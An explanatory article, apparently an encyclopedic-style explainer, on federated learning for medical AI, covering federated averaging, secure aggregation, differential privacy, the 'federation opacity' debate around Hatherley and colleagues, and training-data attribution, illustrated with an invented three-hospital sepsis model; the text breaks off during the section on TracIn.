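# Why clinicians often cannot explain the recommendations of medical AI trained across hospitals

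## How hospitals train a shared model, and how it produces a recommendation

Federated learning lets several institutions train one machine-learning model together while each keeps its own data. In medicine, the institutions are mostly hospitals, and the data are patient records such as blood results, scans, diagnoses and notes. Records from many hospitals cover more patients, and more unusual ones, than any single hospital treats, but privacy law and hospital policy often prevent hospitals from moving them to one place. In federated learning, a central computer instead sends each hospital a copy of the model. The hospital trains the copy on its own computers and sends back only the model's updated numbers, which the central computer merges into a model that all the hospitals share.

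Federated learning began with mobile phones. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the name at Google, where the researchers wanted to train models on photos and typed text without collecting them. A hospital federation has a handful of institutions with large, curated datasets, whereas Google had millions of phones with a little data each.

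Clinicians often cannot say how a model trained across hospitals reached its recommendation. Complex models are hard to interpret wherever they are trained, and when hospitals train one together, nobody can examine the full training data. Hatherley, Søgaard and colleagues (2025) named this second problem federation opacity in *Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI*.

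### One round of training

Training runs in rounds, often many of them. A coordinating server manages each round, and the participating hospitals (called clients or nodes in technical papers) train the model.

1. The server sends the current global model to the hospitals taking part. At this point the model is a long list of numbers, its parameters or weights.
2. Each hospital trains the model on its own records. Its computers run the model on past patients, compare the outputs with what actually happened to those patients, and shift every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. They may go through the records several times.
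3. Each hospital sends the server its local update, meaning the change that training made to the weights. The records stay where they are.
4. The server combines the updates into a new global model, and the next round starts from there.

Some federations have no central server. *Recent Methodological Advances in Federated Learning for Healthcare* (2023) describes a decentralised arrangement in which the sites pass the model among themselves.

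For step 4, McMahan and colleagues proposed federated averaging, which remains a common baseline. The new value of each weight is

$$w = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_k$$

where $w_k$ is the value that hospital $k$ reached in its own training, $n_k$ is the number of patients it trained on, and $n$ is the total across all hospitals. A hospital with twice the patients has twice the pull.

The average is weighted this way because, if every hospital takes exactly one training step using all its records, the result equals the step that training on the pooled records would have taken. In practice, participants take many steps between averages because communication is slow. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds with this approach, but it no longer exactly matches pooled training. They also warned that averaging separately trained neural networks can in general produce an arbitrarily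 bad model. When they averaged two digit-recognition networks that had started from different random weights, the result was a bad model, but when both had started from the same weights, the average performed better than either network. It therefore matters that every hospital begins the round with the same model.

### A sepsis alert from three hospitals

Suppose three hospitals train a model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection in which the body damages its own organs. The model uses blood lactate, in millimoles per litre, and respiratory rate, in breaths per minute. Lactate tends to rise when tissues are short of oxygen. All the figures in this example are invented and should not be used to treat patients.

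In the last round, the three hospitals arrive at quite different weights for lactate:

| Hospital | Patients | Share of all patients | Local lactate weight | Share × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| B | 3,000 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| C | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Shared model | 10,000 | 1.0 | | **0.50** |

The shared weight is 0.50. If all three hospitals had instead found a weight of 0.5, the sum would be 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.05, which is also 0.50. The finished model is therefore the same whether the hospitals agree completely or, as in the first case, lactate counts for three times as much at Hospital A as at Hospital C. One equation with three unknowns has infinitely many solutions, so nobody can work out from the 0.50 alone what each hospital found.

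With its remaining weights filled in, the shared model is

log-odds of sepsis = −2.5 + 0.5 × lactate + 0.05 × respiratory rate

Log-odds are convenient for adding up evidence. A score $z$ converts to a probability of $1/(1+e^{-z})$, so a score of zero is 50%, positive scores are above 50% and negative scores below it. The hospitals have set the system to send a clinical alert whenever the probability passes 50%.

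A patient at Hospital C has a lactate of 3.0 and a respiratory rate of 28. Her score is −2.5 + 1.5 + 1.4 = 0.4, which converts to a risk of about 60%, and the alert goes off. If Hospital C had used its own lactate weight of 0.2 and kept the rest of the model the same, her score would have been −0.5 and her risk about 38%, with no alert. Evidence from patients her clinician has never seen, at the other two hospitals, raises her risk above the alert threshold.

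This model has only three numbers, so anyone with a calculator can retrace the score. Real models may have millions. McMahan and colleagues trained one network with 1,663,370 parameters just to recognise handwritten digits. Federated averaging treats each of those parameters the same way it treats the lactate weight, but in a network that large, usually no single parameter stands for lactate. Researchers have already applied federated learning to sepsis prediction. Hatherley and colleagues list a 2024 model by Pan and colleagues for the risk of sepsis and acute kidney injury.

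### Same variables or same patients

The sepsis example is a case of horizontal federation because the hospitals record the same variables about different patients. "Lactate" and the diagnosis codes must mean the same thing in every database for this to work. In a Taiwanese study of deaths from COVID-19, *Using machine learning methods to investigate the impact of comorbidities*, hospitals in Taipei, Hsinchu and Yunlin also held identical variables on different people. They trained from the same starting model and sent their encrypted updates to a server.

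In vertical federation, the institutions hold different variables about the same patients. Hatherley and colleagues give the example of a hospital and a health insurer. The sepsis model could also take this form if a laboratory held every patient's lactate and a monitoring service held the respiratory rates. For the patient above, the laboratory would calculate 0.5 × 3.0 = 1.5, the monitoring service would calculate 0.05 × 28 = 1.4, and someone would have to add both results to the −2.5. Neither institution could compute the risk alone, and they would first have to match their records for the same person.

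Horizontal federation gives every hospital an identical copy of the model, while vertical federation gives each institution its own local model, which may perform differently from the others.

### When the hospitals' data differ

Hospitals' data often differ even when the column headings match, because hospitals treat different populations, buy different equipment, code diagnoses differently and disagree about who counts as a case. Such data are called heterogeneous or, in technical papers, "non-IID" (not independent and identically distributed). McMahan and colleagues define non-IID data as data for which one participant's training error may be an arbitrarily bad guide to the error over everybody's data. A hospital that trains extensively on its own records can then move the model's weights to values that work poorly for the other hospitals.

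The lactate weights of 0.6 and 0.2 might differ because of the hospitals' testing habits. If Hospital A measures lactate in everyone with a fever, and Hospital C only in patients who already look very ill, then lactate will separate septic from non-septic patients much better in A's records than in C's, even though the body works the same way in both places. The average of 0.50 would then reflect both how lactate relates to sepsis and which patients each hospital tests.

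How much heterogeneity reduces a shared model's performance depends on the federation. *Federated Learning Performance Depends on Site Variation in Global HIV Data Consortia* used records of 22,234 people with HIV at six sites in five countries to predict death, tuberculosis and AIDS-defining cancers. The federated models performed nearly as well as models trained on pooled data and clearly better than models trained at single sites. The benefit varied with the size of the site and with how much the sites differed, and further local training often helped.

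In *Nationwide federated learning for histopathology*, Babendererde, Lemke and colleagues (2026) trained a model to outline tissue types on microscope slides, using computers at German university hospitals in Cologne, Essen and Leipzig. They scored it by the Dice coefficient, which runs from 0 for no overlap with the reference outline to 1 for a perfect match. On slides of colorectal cancer, the Leipzig site, which trained on images from Munich, scored 0.691. Cologne and Essen, which both trained on images from Cologne, scored 0.822 and 0.748. The researchers suggest that the different origin of the slides explains the gap. It may, but the gap could easily have other causes, because the colorectal training set held only 12 cases and scores on their breast cancer dataset varied even more, from 0.661 to 0.854.

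Researchers have designed alternatives to plain averaging, such as FedProx, for data that differ between sites. Babendererde and colleagues kept to plain averaging because the alternatives need more tuning and they wanted a simple deployment.

### Secure aggregation: hiding each hospital's update

Even when patient records stay at the hospital, the model updates it sends can reveal some of what is in them. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) give the example of a phone keyboard in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*. Some weights in a typing model change only if the user has typed a particular word, so anyone who reads the update can tell which of these words the user typed. Similarly, if a hospital model had a separate weight for each diagnosis code, a change in the weight for a rare disease would show that the hospital had treated someone with that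 disease.

The server needs only the sum of the hospitals' updates to compute their average. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that gives the server this sum without revealing the individual updates. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One hospital adds the mask to its update before sending it, and the other subtracts the mask from its own.

In the sepsis example, each hospital has to report its patient count times its lactate weight. The mask is 700 between A and B, 2,500 between A and C, and 400 between B and C.

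| Hospital | True value | Masks | Message to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,600 | +700 +2,500 | 6,800 |
| B | 1,200 | −700 +400 | 900 |
| C | 200 | −2,500 −400 | −2,700 |
| Sum | 5,000 | 0 | **5,000** |

The server adds the three messages to get 5,000, then divides by 10,000 patients to get 0.50. Each message is useless on its own. In a real protocol, the arithmetic also wraps around at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock, so that a masked value looks like any other random number. This requires whole numbers, so *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026), which applies the method to recordings of brain activity, first converts each update into integers of limited size. Because an update may contain millions of values, each pair of hospitals agrees only on a short secret and expands it into a mask of the right length.

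If C's connection fails after the hospitals have agreed on their masks, the messages from A and B add up to 7,700 instead of their true total of 4,800. The extra 2,900 consists of masks that C's message would have cancelled. Bonawitz and colleagues solve this by having every participant give the others pieces of its secrets, so that enough of the remaining participants can together reconstruct the missing masks. But a server could then claim that C had dropped out when its message was merely late, collect the pieces, and unmask C's message. To prevent this, each participant adds a second, private mask, and the remaining participants will release pieces of only one of the two kinds of mask for any given participant.

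This protection is weaker for three hospitals than for ten thousand phones. Every hospital receives the shared model, so each can work out the total of 5,000. If B and C share their numbers, they can subtract 1,200 and 200 from the total to get A's 3,600. In a federation of two, a hospital that knows the patient counts could work out the other's number on its own.

### Differential privacy: limiting what the result reveals

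Secure aggregation produces an exact sum, but that sum, or the model built from it, may still contain information about individual patients. An attacker can sometimes test whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Hatherley and colleagues note that this is easiest when the training set is small.

Differential privacy addresses the problem by making the result partly random. Take two datasets, $D$ and $D'$, that differ in one record, and let $M$ be the whole training procedure. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible results,

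$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the probability of any result, and smaller values mean stronger privacy. δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceeding that limit. Suppose training without one patient's record would produce a lactate weight above 0.5 in 30% of runs. With ε at 0.1 and δ at zero, adding her record can raise this to at most about 33%, so someone who sees the finished weight learns almost nothing about whether she was in the data.

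The usual way to meet the condition is to cap how much any one record can contribute to an update and then add random noise in proportion to the cap. With 10,000 patients, a single record barely changes the average, so a little noise is enough to hide its effect.

The same formula can protect a whole hospital if $D$ and $D'$ differ by everything one hospital contributes, but with only three hospitals this takes a lot of noise. Without Hospital A, the average lactate weight would be 0.35 instead of 0.50, and the noise has to blur that difference to hide whether A took part. The difference also determines whether the patient at Hospital C gets an alert, because with a weight of 0.35 her score is −0.05, just under the threshold. A small federation therefore needs much less noise to hide a patient's participation than a hospital's.

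Even at the level of patients, the noise has drawbacks. Hatherley and colleagues cite research in which differential privacy lowered accuracy, produced gaps in performance between groups of patients, or made the model harder to explain. They add that these protections need more computing power than many healthcare organisations have.

### From research into care

Most federated medical models described in published work are still at the research stage, and much of that work never involves a second hospital. Researchers often split one dataset into simulated hospitals on a single machine. *Federated learning for cardiovascular disease prediction*, a review of 22 studies, found that eight relied mainly on simulation and nine used real data from several sites. Only six tested the model at a site left out of training or on other external data, and one tested it on patients from a later period.

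Peltonen and Chomutare (2026) report in *Federated learning's uncomfortable truth* that 5.2% of 612 healthcare studies had a real-world clinical application. The figure comes from a 2024 review, so it doesn't cover the last two years. From 2022 to 2025, they helped build a network of nine institutions in five Nordic and Baltic countries to detect medical implants and adverse drug reactions in clinical notes. Firewall settings alone took weeks, agreeing on a code of conduct took months, and Europe had no legal framework for a health data network across several countries.

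Several pilots have shown that training a model across hospitals is technically feasible. The German slide study ran over the internet between real hospitals and through their firewalls, though it used public datasets rather than the hospitals' own patient data. In January 2026 Taiwan's health ministry launched a national platform after a trial with 16 hospitals, and the minister spoke of extending it to nearly 100 regional hospitals, according to 林 (2026), in *衛福部拚AI模式開發！啟用「跨國聯邦學習平台」 促成台泰合作*.

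After training, routine use requires a model to produce recommendations during ordinary care, staff to monitor whether it still works, and someone to answer for its mistakes. The published accounts of these pilots cover training and connections between sites, but none describes clinicians acting on a federated model's alerts day to day. Hospitals may be using such models without publishing anything about them, so the literature is a poor guide to how many are in use.

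## Two things hidden from the clinician: the model's reasoning and other hospitals' data

When the sepsis alert goes off at Hospital C, the clinician sees a risk of about 60% and may want to know why. She could be asking which measurements raised the score, how the model calculated it, where the model's weights came from, or whether she should start treatment. Different methods address these questions, and a good answer to one can leave the others unanswered.

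### Four questions about one alert

The easiest question is which inputs mattered. In the sepsis model, lactate added 1.5 to the patient's score and respiratory rate added 1.4, so they mattered about equally. A large network's output isn't a simple sum of contributions from each input, so researchers use feature attribution, which estimates how much each input moved the output for one patient.

Saying what the model computed is harder, because the answer has to hold for other patients too. Suppose a second model also starts from −2.5 but adds 1.5 whenever lactate is at least 3.0, and 1.4 whenever the respiratory rate is at least 25. For this patient, both models give a score of 0.4, with the same contributions from the same inputs. If her lactate had been 2.9, the original model would have put her risk at 59% and the second model at 25%. The clinician can't tell from one patient's input scores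 which model produced them. Researchers address this problem by building interpretable-by-design models, whose own structure serves as the explanation, or by looking inside a network for circuits, groups of units that together carry out one step of the computation.

She might also ask which past patients led the model to this output. The alert depends on a lactate weight of 0.50, and Hospital A's patients account for 0.36 of that. Training-data attribution estimates which individual records led to an output. Hospital-level attribution estimates the influence of all the data from one hospital. A federated query, which returns only a summary from each hospital, can show what kinds of patients the records describe.

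Finally, she has to decide whether acting on the alert is justified. Suppose Hospital C looks up the last 100 patients to whom the model gave a risk of about 60%, and finds that 38 of them had sepsis. Staff would then know that the model overstates the risk at their hospital, without understanding the model or seeing another hospital's records. The decision also depends on facts outside the model, so a clinician who knew exactly how it works and which patients it learned from could still be right to ignore the alert. For example, the patient may have just had a seizure, which can raise lactate without infection, or unnecessary antibiotics might do the patient serious harm.

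| Question | Answer for the sepsis alert | Methods that address it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which inputs mattered? | Lactate +1.5, respiratory rate +1.4 | Feature attribution | Inference opacity |
| What did the model compute? | The three-number formula | Interpretable-by-design models, study of circuits | Inference opacity |
| Which past patients led to this? | For the lactate weight, mostly Hospital A's | Training-data attribution, hospital-level attribution, federated queries | Federation opacity |
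| Is acting on it justified? | Depends on results at Hospital C and on the patient | Local testing, monitoring, clinical judgement | Both, indirectly |

### Inference opacity

Inference opacity is the inability to determine why a model gives a certain output for a certain input. In their 2025 preprint, Hatherley and colleagues give the example of a model that puts an outpatient's chance of readmission within thirty days at 82%. Her physician knows the model's input and output but cannot follow the reasoning in between.

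A model can be opaque in this sense even if nobody is keeping it secret. An engineer with a full list of a network's million or more weights can reproduce the 82% exactly by doing all the multiplications in order and still not know why this patient scored higher than the one before her. But secrecy can have the same effect on the user. If a company sold the three-number sepsis formula in a sealed program, the clinician at Hospital C could explain the alert no better than if a network had produced it.

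Hatherley and colleagues also discuss update opacity, which arises when a new version of a model gives a different output for the same inputs and the user cannot tell why. If another round of training moved the lactate weight from 0.50 to 0.35, the patient's alert would disappear, although nothing about her had changed. A clinician who had learned when to trust the old version would have to learn this again for the new one. The preprint cites research in which updates suddenly made people and AI systems perform worse together. A newer version may be better on average and still be wrong about this patient.

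### Federation opacity

Federation opacity means that no stakeholder can access, analyse or curate (select, clean and correct) the full data on which a federated model was trained. Each participating hospital can do this only with its own records. The developers, who usually assemble the dataset in ordinary machine learning, cannot do it with any hospital's records.

The words "any stakeholder" and "full" matter because the preprint's own wording is looser. It refers to stakeholders who cannot access, analyse or curate the data a model was trained on. Read literally, this would cover almost every medical model in use, because clinicians rarely see training data. In one of the published commentaries on the argument, *Does Swarm Learning Solve Federation Opacity?*, Bak, Warnat-Herresthal and colleagues (2026) take federation opacity to mean that no stakeholder can inspect the full dataset.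 On that reading, it is a property of the whole arrangement and, unlike inference opacity, does not depend on who is using the model.

Accessing, analysing and curating data are also separate abilities. An investigator who runs a federated query can analyse Hospital A's records without opening them, for instance by counting how many patients with a fever had a lactate test, but she can't correct a wrong diagnosis in one. A federation that allows many kinds of query therefore has less federation opacity than one that only exchanges model updates.

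### The double black box argument

Hatherley and colleagues call the combination of the two opacities the double black box problem. Their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Users of many medical models, and of deep networks in particular, cannot determine why the model gives a certain output for a certain input.
2. Federated training does not change this. In their example, a federated model gives a patient a 73% chance of developing breast cancer within five years. She asks her doctor how it got there, and the doctor cannot say for sure.
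3. A developer who trains a model centrally can inspect the training data and correct them.
4. In a federation, each hospital can inspect and correct only its own records, and the developer has no access to any of them.
5. Stakeholders in a federated deep network therefore understand neither the model's reasoning nor the data behind it.
6. Many of a model's faults come from its training data, and it is hard to find or repair such faults without seeing the data.
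7. A federated model can therefore contain faults that a developer could have found and repaired if the same records had been in one place.

The preprint applies this reasoning to security, performance, bias, accountability, fairness and explainability. On explainability, it claims that federation makes it impossible to attribute outputs to training data, but acknowledges that researchers can still explain outputs by input features and circuits.

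The argument is strongest for faults that show up only when someone compares hospitals. According to the preprint, dentistry alone uses more than 100 models of CT scanner, whose images differ in contrast, noise and sharpness. Labels differ too, since one hospital may have a first-year resident assign them while another has several experienced people agree on each one. Each dataset might look normal to the staff who compiled it. A developer who could view all the scans together would probably notice the difference quickly, but nobody in a federation can do that.

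The fourth premise doesn't hold for every federated model. The German slide study used public datasets, so one person could have examined all the training images. Researchers who simulate a federation on one machine can also see all the data. Federated training produces federation opacity only when the records are private, which they would be in nearly all clinical use. A method that explains a federated model well in a simulation may therefore have relied on data that nobody in a real federation could see.

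Studies of federated learning in healthcare can provide some information about their training data, although Hatherley and colleagues write that they cannot provide any. The HIV study described earlier reported how many people and sites its records covered. Hospitals can publish counts, age ranges and rates of disease without releasing records, and many already do so for ordinary research.

In *The future of digital health with federated learning* (2020), Rieke, Hancox and colleagues saw potential for models that make unbiased decisions and are sensitive to rare diseases. A later preprint responds that adding hospitals adds patients but not necessarily variety, and that developers cannot look for the rare cases, check their labels or add more of them. A published count of 40 patients with a rare disease, for example, would not show whether the 40 diagnoses were correct. Some biases would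 remain even if developers could inspect all the data. The preprint notes that Black patients tend to receive weaker pain relief than White patients who report similar pain, and a model trained on records of that treatment could learn the disparity even if the records were accurate.

### Three test cases

If inference opacity and federation opacity are different, each should be able to occur without the other. The sepsis model from the three hospitals has only federation opacity, because its formula is readable but nobody can read all 10,000 records behind it. Suppose a laboratory at Hospital A had recorded some lactate values in milligrams per decilitre instead of millimoles per litre, making the numbers about nine times as large. Training would then have produced the wrong lactate weight, but the formula would still look sensible. A clinician would notice a negative weight, because it would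 mean that more lactate lowers the risk of sepsis, but she has no way to tell that 0.50 should have been 0.70. A readable model therefore exposes only faults in the training data that are large enough to contradict what clinicians already know.

A deep network that one hospital trains on its own records has only inference opacity. If an alert looks wrong, the developers can open the records, find mislabelled patients, correct them, retrain the network and check whether the alert goes away. This is slow and expensive but possible. Even after all this, they could still be unable to say how the network combines a patient's inputs into a score.

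The third case is a company's proprietary model. The company bought records from many hospitals, which it holds in one place, and trained a deep network on them. Its developers can inspect all the training data, so the model has no federation opacity in the strict sense. But the company does not show its customers the records or the network's weights, so the clinician cannot see them.

| Model | Can the clinician follow its reasoning? | Can anyone inspect all the training data? | What training data can her hospital inspect? |
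|---|---|---|---|
| Federated scoring rule | Yes | No | Its own share |
| Network trained on one hospital's records | No | Yes, the hospital | All |
| Company's proprietary network | No | Yes, the company | None |
| Federated deep network | No | No | Its own share |

### Does federation hurt the clinician or the investigator?

Hospital C can see none of the training records if it uses the company's product. As a member of a federated network, it would hold 1,000 of the 10,000 records and a full copy of the model, so its technical staff could test how the model behaves and compare it with a version trained on local patients. Its clinician would arguably be better off than one whose hospital uses the company's product. But if Hospital C only bought the finished federated model from outside, she would have no more access than the company's customer.

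The difference is in what an investigator can do. If the company's model starts missing cases of sepsis, its own engineers can search the data the same afternoon, and a regulator with the right powers could order them to. In the federation, the investigator has to approach three hospitals, each with its own rules and its own staff to run the search, and may never be able to compare records from different hospitals directly. Most of the harms that Hatherley and colleagues describe in the preprint involve this kind of limit, such as developers being unable to detect an attack, correct a skewed dataset or find the hospital responsible for an error. In the breast cancer example, by contrast, the doctor would have been just as unable to explain the recommendation if the same network had been trained in one place.

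Federation still affects the clinician indirectly. She has no time to audit training data, so she relies on someone else having done it. Someone could have audited the data behind the company's model, but nobody could have checked the federated model's data as a whole, so she needs other reasons to trust it, such as its results on local patients.

Even a company that can inspect its data may not do so, or may not tell anyone what it found. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI, meaning models built for many different tasks, to publish a summary of how they trained their models. In March 2026 the ADAPT Centre reported, in *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab*, that only four providers, all with small or open-source models, had published one nearly a year after the requirement began. Medical devices come under different rules,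 so the figure doesn't carry over directly, but it suggests that training data held in one place can remain closed to everyone outside the company.

### From the preprint to the journal article

The *American Journal of Bioethics* published the argument in 2026 as *Federation Opacity and the Promise of Federated Learning in Healthcare*, by Hatherley, Søgaard and colleagues. Federation opacity is still the central idea. According to the abstract, it leads to problems of fairness and accountability between institutions and a special vulnerability to data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data. Hatherley and colleagues also argue that several claims about the benefits of federated learning are exaggerated, misleading or incomplete, often because of federation opacity.

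The title no longer includes the phrase "double black box", and the abstract mentions neither the phrase nor explainability. Two of the published commentaries also summarise the article without mentioning explainability. Abstracts leave a lot out, so these omissions are evidence of a change in emphasis but not of a retraction. The new emphasis suits the argument better, because fairness, accountability and protection against attack mainly concern the people who run and investigate a federation.

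In the sepsis example, suppose an attacker takes over Hospital C's computers and wants the model to ignore lactate. Hospital C has a tenth of the patients, so the shared weight on lactate is 0.36 + 0.12 + 0.1 × C's weight, and the attacker can bring it to zero by sending −4.8. The patient's score then falls from 0.4 to −1.1 and her risk to 25%, so the model gives no alert. Tampering with the update itself in this way is called model poisoning. An attacker could instead leave the training program alone and change diagnoses in the records, which is called data poisoning. The preprint cites research in which model poisoning did more damage.

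If the server received each hospital's update separately, −4.8 would stand out next to 0.6 and 0.4. With secure aggregation, it receives only the sum of each hospital's patient count times its weight, which is 3,600 + 1,200 − 4,800 = 0. A lactate weight of zero would look strange in a model with three numbers, but a strange value among a million or more might easily go unnoticed. Secure aggregation therefore hides one of the few signs of an attack that are still visible in federated training.

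One simple form of a defence called robust aggregation uses the middle value instead of the average. With 0.6, 0.4 and −4.8, the middle value is 0.4, and the attack fails. But if Hospital C is honest and sends 0.2, the middle value is still 0.4, so the defence discards a true finding about C's patients. The defence also needs the individual values, which basic secure aggregation hides. The preprint mentions reduced robustness and difficulties with large federations, and notes that few studies have even required the server to verify who is sending an update.

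Unfairness can arise without any attacker. Under federated averaging, a hospital with unusual patients has little effect on the shared model unless it is large. Counting the three hospitals equally would lower the lactate weight from 0.50 to 0.40. That is closer to the 0.2 that Hospital C found in its own patients but further from Hospital A's 0.6, so patients at A might get worse predictions. Hatherley and colleagues call this levelling down. They also worry about free riders, hospitals that contribute few or careless records but receive the same model as everyone else. Developers who cannot see the records have trouble telling a careless hospital from one with unusual patients.

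For a similar reason, it is harder to hold anyone accountable for errors. If bad labels from one hospital cause mistakes in treatment at all three, it may be impossible to trace the mistakes to their source. The developers might then have to withdraw the model from every hospital, including those whose data were fine, while they redesign it. Hatherley and colleagues add that errors become more dangerous as the federation grows, because a fault that would harm a few patients at one rural clinic could affect patients at 50 hospitals on four continents.

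### Does removing the server help?

Some of these complaints predate the term federation opacity. In *Federated learning is not a cure-all for data ethics*, Bak, Madai and colleagues (2024) criticised treating federated learning as a technical fix for an ethical problem. They raised concerns about data poisoning, unfair contributions and the difficulty of detecting bias when each hospital sees only its own data. They also argued that keeping records at each hospital does not by itself justify using them.

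Hatherley and colleagues illustrate that objection in the preprint with an imaginary patient who has a history of body dysmorphia, a disorder in which people fixate on flaws they see in their appearance. He discovers that his hospital used his records to help train a model that rates the attractiveness of people who have had nose surgery. When he tries to withdraw his consent to data sharing, an administrator tells him that the hospital never needed his consent because it shared no data.

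In August 2026, Bak and colleagues, some of whom had co-written the 2024 critique, asked whether swarm learning would reduce federation opacity. Swarm learning is decentralised training in which a network of equal participants replaces the coordinating server. At set intervals, the network chooses one participant as a temporary leader, which collects the updates, merges them and sends the new model back to the others. A blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter afterwards, coordinates the process and records who took part, when each update arrived and whether everyone followed the agreed protocol. In a 2021 study, Warnat-Herresthal and colleagues used swarm learning to train classifiers for COVID-19, tuberculosis and leukaemia across several clinical institutions, and these did better than classifiers trained at single sites.

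The ledger helps with accountability up to a point. If the lactate weight jumps after a particular round, an investigator can see which hospitals contributed to that round. Bak and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show how good the updates or the underlying data were. An entry showing that Hospital A sent a valid update on time would look the same whether or not A's laboratory had mixed up its units. The ledger also doesn't determine who should investigate when a patient is harmed, or who may expel a hospital.

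They are more optimistic about security, and claim that swarm learning carries less risk of poisoning and privacy attacks than federated or central training. Removing the server does eliminate the risk that it is corrupt or hacked. But Hospital C could still send −4.8, and the hospital leading that round would have to notice.

Bak and colleagues argue more convincingly that the people who hold the data can check it. The hospitals can agree on criteria for which patients to include, how to label them, how well they must represent the population and how much detail to record about each measurement. Each hospital then checks its own records against these criteria before training starts. Local staff may do this better than an outside developer with access to all the data because they know, for example, when a ward changed its testing policy.

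A rule that lactate must be in millimoles per litre would catch the mistake at Hospital A. Differences that no one anticipated are harder to catch. If A and C order lactate tests for different kinds of patients, both sets of records could pass every local check, and the problem would appear only when the two were compared. The hospitals could require each site to report how often it tests, but someone would have to suspect the problem first. Shared rules therefore reduce federation opacity for the faults that participants foresee.

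Agreeing on the rules is also hard. Peltonen and Chomutare found that the institutions in their Nordic-Baltic network interpreted privacy and risk differently, and that specialists from different disciplines disagreed about what counts as knowledge. The swarm learning commentary also comes from people with a stake in the method. Warnat-Herresthal led the 2021 study, and the other writers all take part in a swarm learning project on pandemic preparedness. They still acknowledge the ledger's limits and conclude that any such network, with or without a server, needs clear rules on responsibility, audits and the sharing of benefits.

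### Whose patients shape the model, and who answers for it

Other commentaries in the same issue discuss who gains and loses from federation opacity. In *Whose Federation? Federation Opacity Through a Global Health Lens*, Viens, Dolatabadi and Kong (2026) consider federations that join hospitals in rich and poor countries. They argue that participants may be unable to tell whose patients and diseases have most influenced the model, and that poorer institutions may lack the resources to find out or to object. This concern applies to federated averaging, which gives the largest hospitals the most influence.

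A federation could easily solve part of this problem without exposing any records by publishing each hospital's patient count, which the server already needs to compute the average. Participants would then know how much weight each hospital has in the average, but not how much its patients changed the model's predictions.

Acevedo, AL-Louzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Whose Federation?* that fairness between institutions is not enough, because the communities whose records train the model are not institutions and are not represented in the federation. They call for governance centred on those communities, and regard federated learning as incompatible with open science. This last claim seems too strong as a general rule, since the German slide study was federated and used public data. It fits a federation of private records much better, because outside researchers cannot rerun the training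 to check the result.

Two further commentaries deal with responsibility. *Many Hands, But Who Is In Control?* describes two types of gap in control over federated systems, and *Federation Opacity as Governance Opportunity* proposes a fiduciary model of distributed medical AI. A fiduciary has a duty to put another person's interests first, as a trustee does. The clinician at Hospital C has a duty of care towards her patient, but the staff at Hospitals A and B, whose records raised that patient's estimated risk above the alert threshold, have never treated the patient and would not normally know that she exists. No reply by Hatherley and colleagues had been found by early October 2026.

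## Tracing a recommendation back to the hospitals and patients behind it

The patient at Hospital C got her sepsis alert because of a lactate weight that came mostly from Hospital A. An investigator who doubts the alert could use training-data attribution to ask which of the 10,000 past patients' records led to it, or hospital-level attribution to ask which of the three hospitals' data did.

Hatherley and colleagues argue that federated learning rules out training-data attribution. In their view, federated learning is meant to guarantee that nobody can infer anything about the training data from the model's outputs, and attribution depends on such inferences. Their claim is too strong in general, though nearly true for one kind of privacy protection, because of what attribution methods calculate and which data they need.

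### Influence functions: estimating the effect of one patient

The most direct way to measure a record's effect is to delete it, retrain the model and see what changes. Doing this for every patient in the sepsis example would take 10,000 training runs. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) adapted a method from statistics that estimates the change without retraining.

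Their formula needs a measure of how wrong the model's prediction for a patient is, called the loss, $L$. The gradient of the loss, $\nabla L$, is a list with one number for each weight, showing how fast the loss rises as that weight rises. The Hessian, $H$, shows how quickly the gradient itself changes as the weights move, averaged over all the training records. The influence of a training record $z$ on the patient in question, $z_{\text{test}}$, is

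$$\mathcal{I}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

and deleting $z$ from $n$ records changes her loss by about $-\mathcal{I}/n$. On the right of the formula is the pull of the training record on the weights. The Hessian turns this pull into an actual shift, which is smaller if the other records resist it, and the patient's own gradient turns the shift into a change in her prediction.

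Suppose Hospital A treated a man with a lactate of 8.0 and a respiratory rate of 20, and recorded that he did not have sepsis. The shared model estimates his risk at 92%, so including his record in training lowers the lactate weight. His gradient for that weight is 0.92 × 8.0, about 7.4. If the Hessian's entry for lactate is 1.0 and the other weights stay fixed, deleting his record would raise the lactate weight by 7.4 ÷ 10,000, from 0.5000 to about 0.5007. The estimated risk for the patient at Hospital C would rise by about 0.05 percentage points. Most single records in a large dataset have effects this small, so influence scores are mainly useful for ranking records for review.

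Koh and Liang checked their estimates on images of handwritten digits. They chose a test image that a simple model had misread and took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on it. They then retrained the model without each one in turn. The estimated and actual changes matched closely.

The mathematics assumes that the loss curves upwards everywhere and that training has reached its minimum. Deep networks generally meet neither condition. Koh and Liang report that the estimates are still informative for networks. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) are more sceptical in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, because training modern networks rarely gets that close to the minimum. A federated model may be even further from it, since an average of several hospitals' weights may not minimise the loss on any hospital's data.

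### TracIn: following the training steps

Garima and colleagues avoid the Hessian by following the training itself. Whenever training uses a record, the weights move a little and the loss for the patient in question goes up or down. Their method, TracIn, adds up these changes for each record. Keeping track of every step would be impractical, so the usual version works from checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved along the way:

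$$\text{TracInCP}(z, z') = \sum_{i} \eta_i\, \nabla \ell(w_i, z) \cdot \nabla \ell(w_i, z')$$

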